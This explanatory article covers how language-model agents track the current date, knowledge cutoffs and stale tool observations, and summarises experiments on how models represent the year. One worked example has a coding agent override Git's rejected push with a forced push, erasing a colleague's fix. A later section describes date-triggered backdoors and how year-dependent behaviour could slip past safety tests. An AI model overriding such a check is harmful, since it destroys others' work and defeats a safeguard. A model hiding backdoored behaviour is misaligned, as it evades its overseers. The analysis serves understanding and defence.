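# How language-model agents keep track of the present: the current date, the knowledge cutoff and stale observations

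## What an agent knows about the present and how it goes wrong

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools (a file reader, a web search, a command line) and reading their results until it finishes a task. Agents often need information about the present, such as today's date, the current version of a software library, or the content of a file that other people are also editing.

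An agent's knowledge of the present comes from two sources, neither of which updates automatically when the world changes. Training gives the model extensive knowledge of the world up to some date. Its context, all the text the model can see when it produces its next output (instructions, conversation, earlier tool results), contains whatever information it has received since.

### Training data and the cutoff

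Developers build a model in two stages. Anthropic (2026) says that its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first pretrained on large and varied datasets, from which it learned language, and then given substantial post-training to make it an assistant. The data included public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic text that other models wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, and the developer normally freezes them when training ends. If a library's maintainers publish a new version a week later, the weights stay the same.

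A model's reported cutoff is the date at which its developer says the training data end. Developers sometimes give two dates. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes the training data cutoff, which covers all the training data, from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, these are July 2025 and February 2025. The two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the model's technical documentation gives May 2025 as the reliable date. Tests of what models can actually answer produce another date, the effective cutoff, which can differ by subject. Many models have no official cutoff. Jozefiak (2026) examined 20 models from eight laboratories in *How Stale Is Your AI?* and found a cutoff published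 by the laboratory for only ten.

The cutoff matters because people use a model long after it. The developer still has to finish training, test the model and release it, and customers then build products on it that run for a year or more. For three models, the makers and sellers publish all the dates needed to calculate how old the model's knowledge is. The dates for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic, those for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, and those for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the page of the same name by AWS, a cloud provider that also sells access to the model. Ages count from the end of the cutoff month.

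| Model | Reported cutoff | Release | Earliest retirement | Age of knowledge at release | Age at earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 (reliable) | 5 Feb 2026 | 5 Feb 2027 | 8 months | 20 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 Apr 2026 | 8 Sep 2026 (on AWS) | 8 Sep 2027 (on AWS) | 4 months | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 Jul 2026 | 24 Jul 2027 | 2 months | 14 months |

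The gap between cutoff and release seems to have narrowed. Google's *Gemini models* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview a cutoff of January 2025, ten months before the model's last update in November 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a June 2026 cutoff for all four models in the company's current line, the oldest of which had come out in September. But most of the age in the last column builds up after release, and a later cutoff doesn't reduce that part.

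A newer model does not always bring newer knowledge either. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 but has the same two cutoffs that Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives for the earlier model. Chat products replace models faster than the interfaces other companies build on. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old, and it has set 23 December 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, from ChatGPT. Even so, Sol's knowledge will be about ten months old by then, based on the cutoff of 16 February 2026 in Jozefiak's list.

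### Why a model has no clock

Most programs get the time from the computer they run on. A language model computes its output from its weights and its context, and neither contains a clock. Given the same context in January and in June, a model assigns the same probabilities to every possible next word. Today's date can therefore affect the output only through text in the context.

An agent can learn the current date from its system prompt (the instructions and facts that come before the conversation), if the developer has written it there, or by calling a tool that returns it. If it has neither, it may be able to estimate the date from clues such as the newest email in a folder or the last line of a log. Without such clues, it can only guess from its training data, and the latest year that appears often in that data may well be over.

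The same is true of any event after the cutoff. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for under three weeks to comply with US export controls. On his blog, Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt in which Anthropic describes the suspension and explains that the model knows of it "only from this notice" because it happened after the training data ended. Without that passage, the model would have no information about the suspension unless a user or a tool supplied it.

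Agents also lack information about elapsed time, because the usual conversation format records who wrote each message but not when. Two consecutive messages look the same whether a second or a weekend separates them. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) call this "temporal blindness", meaning that agents by default act as if nothing has changed since the last message. Developers can add a timestamp to every message, but whether agents then use it well has to be tested.

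### Why every tool result is a snapshot

The harness, the software around the model, runs the agent's loop. It assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer, which ends the task, or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the context as text, and sends the longer context back to the model. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, treat the context just before step $t$ as a list that starts with the prompt $p$. Each earlier step $i$ adds the tool call $a_i$ and then its result, the observation $o_i$.

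$$C_t = (p,\; a_1, o_1,\; a_2, o_2,\; \ldots,\; a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

An observation is a copy, and an ordinary harness doesn't update it when the original changes. If an agent reads a file at step 3 and somebody edits the file at step 5, the model still receives the old text at every later step, in the same form as a new result. The same can happen with a database record, the status of a bug report or a document in a shared workspace. Liu and colleagues mention a second agent that updates a file the first has already read, a developer who corrects a setting by hand during the run, and an outside database transaction.

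These cases share one definition. An observation $o_i$, which the agent obtained by reading a source $R$ at step $i$, is stale at a later step $j$ if it is still in the context and differs from what reading $R$ at step $j$ would return:

$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C_j \ \text{ and } \ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

The formula comes from Liu and colleagues, who needed it for Concord, their system for repairing such observations. In their example, an agent reads a small web shop's configuration file, which gives free shipping to orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order does not qualify, which was right when it read the file but is now wrong.

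The definition of staleness does not depend on age. A reading can be stale after two seconds, or still accurate after three hours if nobody has changed the file. A stale observation can also become accurate again if someone undoes the change. A fixed rule such as "re-read anything older than ten minutes" is therefore rather crude, because it wastes calls on sources that never change and re-reads quickly changing ones too late.

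A stale observation does not always cause a mistake. If the edit to the shop's file had only corrected a spelling error in a comment, the agent's copy would be stale but its answer about the order would still be right. Liu and colleagues therefore use the term "stale-observation failure" only when the agent treats the old text as current evidence and produces something that contradicts the current source. The definition of a stale observation covers only tool results. If a harness deletes an old file reading to save space but keeps the agent's own remark that "the threshold is 100", the agent can still go wrong even though no stale observation remains.

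The second half of the formula is the difficult part in practice, because the context contains $o_i$ but not $\text{read}_j(R)$, which the agent can get only by reading again. The new reading is also a snapshot, and the source can change again before the agent acts on it. The interval between reading and acting is the check-to-use gap (in security writing, time-of-check to time-of-use). Re-reading shortens this gap but does not eliminate it.

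### Three errors in one task

Suppose that in November 2026 a small company asks a coding agent to add a spreadsheet export to its billing software. The model's training data end in August 2025, and the system prompt contains no date. The team keeps its code in Git, which records every change and lets several people add to a shared line of work, called a branch. At 10:02 the agent reads the branch for this feature and finds only its own earlier changes.

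The agent writes the export function, which needs an outside library for the spreadsheet format. It pins the library to version 2.3, so the software will install only that version. Version 2.3 was the newest when the agent's training data ended, but the maintainers have since released 4.0 and stopped fixing security flaws in the 2.x versions. The agent then adds an entry to the changelog, the team's record of what each release contains, and dates it 2025. The previous entry is from October 2025, so the new date is consistent with the rest of the file.

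At 10:40 the agent tries to push (upload) its work to the shared branch. Git rejects the push because the agent's copy lacks a bug fix that a colleague uploaded at 10:25. But the agent's context still contains the reading from 10:02, which indicated that nobody else was working on the branch. The agent therefore assumes that its own earlier edits caused the rejection, and it pushes again with the option that overrides it, which removes the colleague's fix from the branch.

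The wrong year and the old library version both come from training, but correcting them takes different information. A line in the system prompt giving the date would probably have put the right year in the changelog. It could not have supplied the version number 4.0, because the model's weights contain nothing about that release. At best, the date would give the agent a reason to distrust version 2.3 and look up the current one.

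Unlike the first two errors, the forced push came from something that was true when the agent read it at 10:02 but became false during the task. A model with the correct date in its context and training data up to that morning could have made the same mistake. More recent training data should make the first two errors rarer, at least for a while after each release, but it doesn't help with stale observations. Those probably become more common as agents take on longer tasks and share their files with more people and agents.

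The division by cause is not sharp. A date in the system prompt records when it was written. If the harness writes it only once, at the start of a session, an agent that works past midnight, or whose user leaves on Friday and returns on Monday, has the wrong date for a reason unrelated to training. A version number that the agent looked up on Friday can also be out of date by Monday.

In the story, Git refused the agent's push because the shared branch contained the colleague's fix, but the agent overrode the refusal. An ordinary push is a conditional write, a change that the receiving system applies only if a stated condition still holds at that moment. Here the condition is that the shared branch contains nothing missing from the copy being pushed. Safety therefore depends on when an agent re-checks before it acts, what it does with the result, and whether it has the power to override a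 refusal.

Evidence on these errors comes from several sources. Researchers can probe a model with short questions outside any task. This isolates what training left behind, such as the year the model takes as current or the month at which its knowledge of a subject thins out, but it can't show how often an agent acts on it. Benchmarks of generated code come closer to practice, since they count outdated library calls under fixed conditions. The most informative work on stale observations is experimental. After the agent has read something, a researcher changes a file or lets simulated time pass, and so knows exactly what the agent has missed. Incident reports show the harm these errors do in real use, but not how often they occur. Tests of software checks show whether a system can stop an outdated change when the agent fails to notice that it is outdated. Developers' documents show what agents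 receive and are instructed to do, but are only weak evidence of what they then do.

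## Experiments on which year a model takes to be the current one

A coding agent with no date in its context still has to choose a year for a changelog entry and decide whether to write that a feature "arrived in 2025" or "will arrive in 2025". Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford tested whether both choices depend on the same year in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They measured the associative current year, at which a model's verb tense switches from past to present or future, and the declarative current year, which the model states when asked. The two are usually close in a finished model, but an instruction that changes the stated year often doesn't change the year implied by verb tense.

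### The year implied by verb tense

To find the associative year, the researchers give the model an unfinished sentence such as "In 1960 there" and record how probable it makes each next word. They count "was" and "were" as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. (English doesn't separate the last two cleanly, since "In 2025 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled".) They repeat this for every year in a range, such as 1950 to 2050. The associative current year is the first year $y$ for which the past tense is less probable than the present or future:

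$$y^* = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

The rule considers only five words, but in every model tested these words together received more than 90% of the probability on average. The switch also appeared with other sentence openings and in sentences where the verb comes before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2019".

The main test covered 13 base models, which have gone through pretraining but no post-training. On average, the associative year differed from the year of the pretraining cutoff by 0.85 years. An older method, which compares how well a model predicts text from successive months, was off by 2.71 years. When the tense probe was wrong, it was usually too early. The associative year was earlier than the cutoff year for eight models, the same for four, and later for one.

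The associative year seems to come from how often each year occurs with each tense in the training text. The researchers could count this for OLMo2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. OLMo2 is pretrained first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller curated one. Counting only the exact wording of the probe, the researchers found that the data implied 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. Between the stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in OLMo2-1B, which has one billion weights, and from 2022 to 2024 in OLMo2-7B.

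The researchers found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's internal activity that controls the tense it predicts. When they replaced its value with the value from a prompt containing another year, the predicted tense usually changed to match that year. Doing the same with a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the share in which the tense did not need to change. In the early layers, the swap also worked with numbers from sums, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789", so in these layers the model may represent any four-digit number that looks like a year, whether or not the sentence is about time.

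OLMo2's factual answers were a much poorer guide to the year than its grammar, which was nearly up to date with its training data. The researchers asked the models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was correct at their 2023 cutoff for 4% of prompts and one that had been correct earlier for 81%. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and were up to date on 25%. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) had similarly found that Llama 2 mostly answered from earlier knowledge, such as that of 2019, despite its 2022 cutoff. Fine-tuning the model to use its latest knowledge improved its performance on 2022's answers by up to 62%.

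### The year a model states

To measure the declarative year, the researchers gave each model ten requests, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the years in its answers. Base models do badly on this test. After pretraining, OLMo2-1B averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between wordings. The answers became consistent only with supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which the developer trains the model on example requests with good answers. The model then answered 2023 to all ten requests, and the probability it assigned to its answer rose from about 6% to 60%. Later steps hardly changed the year.

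Supervised fine-tuning could explain this either because it teaches the model to follow instructions or because many of its examples contain years. To separate these explanations, the researchers retrained OLMo2-1B on altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, the resulting model always gave 2021 as the current year. They also made eight versions of the data, each with all the years shifted by a constant, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The year the model gave shifted by the same amount, to within a year. Learning to follow instructions thus seems to make the answer consistent, while the years in the examples determine which year it is. Reusing old fine-tuning examples on a newly pretrained model could presumably lead it to give an old year.

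The researchers also disabled parts of OLMo2-7B to find out where the stated year comes from. The parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question. The most influential position was often the first word of the prompt, even when that word had nothing to do with time. The tense probe, by contrast, consistently depended on the digits of the year.

### Attempts to move the year

A developer who wants a model to work with the right year would ideally change both its stated year and its associative year. The easiest method is to write the year in the system prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a version of OLMo2-1B with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, and the associative year matched it in 1.7%. (A table in the same paper gives 94.0% and 2.0%.) Without the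 dated prompt in training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

Even the 1.7% overstates the effect. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target. When told that the year was 1988, for instance, the model stated 1988 but still switched tense at 2022. Only 12 of the 351 targets lie in that range, so the few matches occurred where the target was already close to the model's own year.

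van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting test on Google's Gemma 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, which are newer and in some cases larger.

| Model | Stated year matches target | Tense-implied year matches target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
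| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The paper concludes that prompting fails to shift the associative year "across model families and scales". That seems too strong for the largest Qwen model, which matched the target exactly in more than half the cases. There is no steady trend with size, though, and two smaller Qwen models that always stated the right year almost never switched tense at that year. The low figures for Gemma's stated year are harder to interpret because the stated year is an average over ten answers, so a single deviating answer can prevent an exact match.

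The other methods change the weights. One is the fine-tuning on shifted years described above. Another is weight editing, which makes a small, calculated change to the weights that hold a particular association. The researchers aimed one edit at the stated year and another at the link between years and tenses. The table shows the associative year of OLMo2-1B after each attempt.

| Target | Dated prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of stated year | Edit of tense |
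|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

In the first three columns of results, the stated year was at most one year off. In the last column, the associative year came within six years of every target, but the model still stated 2022 or 2023. No method moved both the stated and the associative year across the whole range of targets.

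Fine-tuning did better than that conclusion suggests, at least at moving the associative year forward, which is what keeping a model current requires. It never moved the year back before 2020, but it moved it forward to 2029 and 2040 almost exactly, and a developer normally needs to move it forward by only a year or two. However, the rule records only the first year at which the tense switches. The researchers also scored how well the tense probabilities from 1900 to 2250 fit the target, with 0 as a perfect score. The fine-tuned models for 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, worse than the score of about 0.69 (in natural logarithms) for a fifty-fifty split in every year, so the tense probably did not switch cleanly.

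How much this matters for agents is uncertain. The models are all open and have at most 27 billion weights, whereas companies mostly build agents on much larger commercial models. The experiments also did not test whether verb tense predicts decisions, such as whether a model that is told it is 2026 but switches tense at 2023 picks an older library or skips a web search. The results still show that a correct answer to "what year is it?" is weak evidence that the rest of a model's output fits that year.

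There is less evidence from commercial models. An informal LessWrong post, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, tests models with questions that name a month but no year. A person would normally take "December" to mean last December. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the title question, and "Yes" again when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. The author saw the same pattern in GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but calls the post low-effort and ran few systematic tests. The models may also have understood the questions differently. In its written reasoning, Gemini took the mammoth question to mean whether mammoths ever lived through a December.

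The date that many chat products supply in the system prompt affects more than the year a model states. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) gave six open models questions whose answers don't depend on time and changed only the date. Between two dates in 2024–2026, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but most of the switches cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only about two percentage points. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) ran nine open models under the dates of 2024 and found gaps of up to 14 points between the best and worst dates on a mathematics benchmark. With that many dates, the extremes will lie far apart even if the variation is random, and the scores had no consistent trend over the year. These effects look like noise, so they aren't evidence that a model adjusts its behaviour to the date it is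 given.

A model can also reject the date it is given, as Google's Gemini 3 did in late 2025. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that most reduced the accuracy of two Llama models. Some dates, in years such as 1963 and 3846, reduced it by up to 36.5 points. The models' standard system text puts their December 2023 cutoff directly above the date, and they often refused to answer because the date seemed inconsistent with the cutoff. None of the 2024–2026 dates the researchers tested caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy, so an ordinary correct date seems safe for these models.

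### Prompts that set an earlier cutoff

Researchers who test forecasting want to ask a model about past events as if it didn't know the outcome, so they instruct it to behave as though its training had ended earlier. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, measured how well this works on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. When asked directly about a fact that had since changed, such as who the US president is given a 2022 cutoff, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. For words that had gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010, the rate was 70.0% under a lenient test that counted any answer that moved closer to the old meaning.

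The rate fell to 19.2% when the later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, a model instructed to answer with a 2018 cutoff should say that the Tokyo Olympics take place in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that postponed them. The models mostly still said 2021 or made the equivalent mistake. The instruction suppressed the fact that the question asked for, but not other knowledge that depended on later events.

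In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved results with a prompt that had the model first restate its cutoff in a short sentence and then recall relevant facts with their years. On the Olympics type of question, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event, the success rate rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. The rates depend heavily on the test, however. With the plain instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer to the Olympics type of question in 56.7% of cases in this paper but in only 14.4% for Gao and colleagues, who used the same prompt on a differently filtered set of questions.

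Knowledge can also affect an answer without appearing in it, and forecasting questions can reveal this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting competitions and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, so the outcomes were probably in the training data. The others had resolved after all the cutoffs. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast both groups equally well. The instruction closed 48% of the accuracy gap between the groups.

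To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers compared GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same questions from late 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but, by their account, before DeepSeek's. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, with 0.21 against 0.23. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this reversal, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

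The three groups got different results on whether reasoning helps. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, succeeded on 72.3% of the Olympics type of question, against 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3. But when Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its share of correct answers fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. Li and colleagues found a larger remaining gap in models trained to reason (0.097) than in the others (0.067), although 98.8% of the reasoning models' reasoning texts contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out which answer fits the cutoff, which is enough for a multiple-choice question, but doesn't stop later knowledge from influencing a probability.

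An agent has the opposite problem, since it must act at a date later than its cutoff. But in both cases, a sentence about the date changes what a model states more reliably than it changes the knowledge the model uses to answer.

### Behaviour trained to depend on the year

The year a model takes as current also matters for safety, because someone can train a model to behave differently once a certain year arrives. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present is called a backdoor. Van Adrichem and colleagues warn that an adversary can trigger a backdoor by manipulating the current year, and cite *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) and *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* by Betley and colleagues (2025). Zahran and colleagues also note that dates can serve as trained triggers, though they planted none themselves. A safety test run under this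 year's date could miss behaviour that starts next year, and none of the eleven widely used evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default. Testing under several dates could help, but it may miss a backdoor that depends on the year implied by the model's training rather than the date in its prompt.

### The best guess without a clock

If an agent has no date, no clock and no clues, it can still do better than to assume that its training data ended today. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's training data end on 31 January 2026, that the developer releases it on 1 July 2026, and that people use it evenly for the next twelve months. The average date of use is then six months after release, or about 1 January 2027. A model that takes its cutoff as the present is 11 months early on average:

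$$\underbrace{5}_{\text{cutoff to release}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{12}{2}}_{\text{half the period of use}} = 11 \text{ months}$$

That guess is never right, since it is already five months early on the day of release. If the model always guessed 1 January 2027 instead, it would be off by three months on average, sometimes early and sometimes late.

The correction depends heavily on how long people keep using the model. If use fell steadily to zero over the twelve months, the average date of use would be four months after release and the correction would be nine months. If use stayed even over two years, the correction would be 17 months. A model can't learn these figures about itself from its pretraining data, but its developer can estimate them. Since the year a model states follows its fine-tuning examples, the developer could also train it to assume a later year by default.

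In the example, half the use falls in 2026 and half in 2027, so even the best guess at the year is right only about half the time. Guessing the year of the cutoff can be worse. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the year after its cutoff, so "2025" is wrong on every day that customers can use it.

The calculation also assumes that the model knows its own cutoff. In the tense experiments, most base models placed the present before the cutoff year. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff. Adding 11 months to such an estimate would still give a date that is too early.

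## Measurements of where a model's knowledge ends

Estimating today's date from a model's training requires an estimate of when the model's knowledge ends. A single date isn't enough, because different sources in the same training set can end years apart. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an effective cutoff for each source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. Later studies extended the idea to subjects by testing the latest date for which a model can answer questions about news or finance.

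### Comparing dated versions of the same text

Wikipedia suits this kind of measurement because it keeps the old versions of its articles. Cheng and colleagues collected 5,000 heavily edited articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on every version, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, it is

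$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every correct next token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The researchers averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For some models, this date was the expected one. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest for that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest for mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

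These training sets are public, so the researchers could search them for an explanation, and they found two reasons. First, new web crawls contain a lot of old text. Developers take much of their data from Common Crawl, which publishes regular snapshots of the web, and a 2023 snapshot includes versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia texts in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Second, the software developers use to remove duplicates misses many of them, including copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. As a result, old versions appear many times, while the texts in the 2023 copy mostly appear once.

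Removing duplicates more thoroughly can make a model's effective cutoff earlier rather than later. The Pile deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When the researchers tested a version of Pythia trained without the extra copies, its effective cutoff was earlier because the older web copies had more influence.

This older method did worse than verb tense in the experiments on the current year. Its larger error is partly due to the comparison van Adrichem and colleagues made, because the method dates the Wikipedia text in a model's training data and they compared the result with the cutoff of the whole training set.

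### Asking about dated events

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used ordinary questions instead. They selected 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week, that nobody could reliably have answered before the event, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

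The researchers put the scores in order of event date and use an algorithm to find the points at which the average changes. With $k$ breaks, which divide the scores into $k+1$ segments, it minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k+1} C(\text{segment}_j) + \beta k$$

Here $C$ measures how poorly a single average fits the scores in a segment, and $\beta$ is a penalty for each break. The algorithm adds a break only if it improves the fit by more than $\beta$, so it can find one break, several or none. The table shows four of the 35 models.

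| Model | Developer's date | Model's own claim | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |

Grok 4 comes closest to having a single cutoff. It averaged 1.67 on events up to November 2024, and its score then fell in two steps a few weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. The last drop fits Anthropic's cutoff date of January 2025, but a user who knew only that date would overestimate what the model knows about 2023 and 2024.

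Pęzik and colleagues speculate that the earlier break marks the end of a first round of pretraining, after which the developer added a smaller amount of newer text. But in their results, the first break falls between 19 and 26 February 2023 for eleven models from nine developers, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. A public data source that they all used might explain the shared timing, or the questions might become harder at that point, though Grok 4 and GPT-4o show no break there.

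Refusals also affect the results. The prompt instructs models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate, and Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 46.8% to 95.1% at its last break. The benchmark therefore finds the date when a model stops giving correct answers, but the model may still know something about later events.

### The same model on another subject

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the newest of these measurements in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They asked models about US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. The models had to choose one of three or four values, with no option to refuse. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing gets about 27% of the remaining questions right.

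Llama 3.3 70B fell to that level after mid-2021, more than two years before its last break on news questions and two and a half years before Meta's reported cutoff. An agent built on this model could answer questions about the politics of 2022 fairly well but almost none about that year's exchange rates. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's reported cutoff of September 2024.

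These dates depend partly on the rule for finding them. Qian and colleagues use the last quarter in which a model's accuracy stays above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015–2020. Changing the threshold moved GPT-5's date by at most one quarter, but for GPT-4o it widened the gap between when the model's knowledge ends and when it stops claiming to know from one quarter to six.

None of the four main models in that study came out in 2026. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), a preprint, covers 15 models from seven developers, including some from 2026. Jia asked each model 20 times for the market outcome in a given month. The effective cutoff was the last month for which the model recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of the attempts, if its answers for earlier months were better than chance. The cutoffs spanned 22 months and were up to eight months earlier than the developers'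 dates.

A model can also have knowledge from after its reported cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that some developers' cutoff dates may cover only the pretraining data, and that the human preference data they collect for later training can contain newer facts. The release date is a safer upper limit, provided the developer doesn't change the weights afterwards.

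### Thin final months and early claims

How thinly a training set covers its last months depends on how quickly people write about new events. Suppose, for illustration, that half of everything people will ever write about a new tax rule appears within six months, half of the remainder in the next six months, and so on. If the rule came in $t$ months before the cutoff, the share of that text which exists in time for training is

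$$s(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/6}$$

That is 11% for a rule that is one month old, 50% after six months and 94% after two years. People have written about the previous rule for years, so it appears in the training data far more often than the new one. *Dated Data* found this kind of imbalance for Wikipedia articles but did not test how it affects a model's answers. Major news may be an exception, since it produces a lot of text within days. On average, ten outlets had reported each story in LLMLagBench, which may be why Grok 4's scores stayed high almost to the end.

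When asked for their cutoff, models also tend to give a date that is too early. LLMLagBench lists the developer's stated cutoff for 23 models. Of these, 17 gave an earlier date, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. The six include three Llama 3 models, which may have repeated the date in their standard system text.

The thin coverage of the final months could explain why a model states a cutoff a few months too early, but some stated cutoffs are off by years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, although its knowledge of news extended to September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its post-training made it cautious, or that it is bad at assessing itself. Such models may instead be repeating training text about older models. September 2021 is the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and six other models from four developers also gave September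 or October 2021 at least once. Fine-tuning on examples written by an older model could have the same effect, since the year a model states also depends on its fine-tuning examples.

A prompt can also easily change the cutoff a model claims. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose reported cutoff is October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that it had no information about such a meeting. When a system prompt put its cutoff in November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The researchers can't confirm that the model had learned the date from later text. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

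### Which facts an agent can recognise as out of date

Even with a full list of its effective cutoffs, an agent couldn't identify from memory which of its facts are out of date. If a rule changed after the training data ended, the weights contain the old rule in the same form as rules that still apply. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers required action. The European Union had set its limit at that level in February 2024, after the model's reported cutoff. The model based its answer on older, less strict American standards and gave no sign that they might be outdated.

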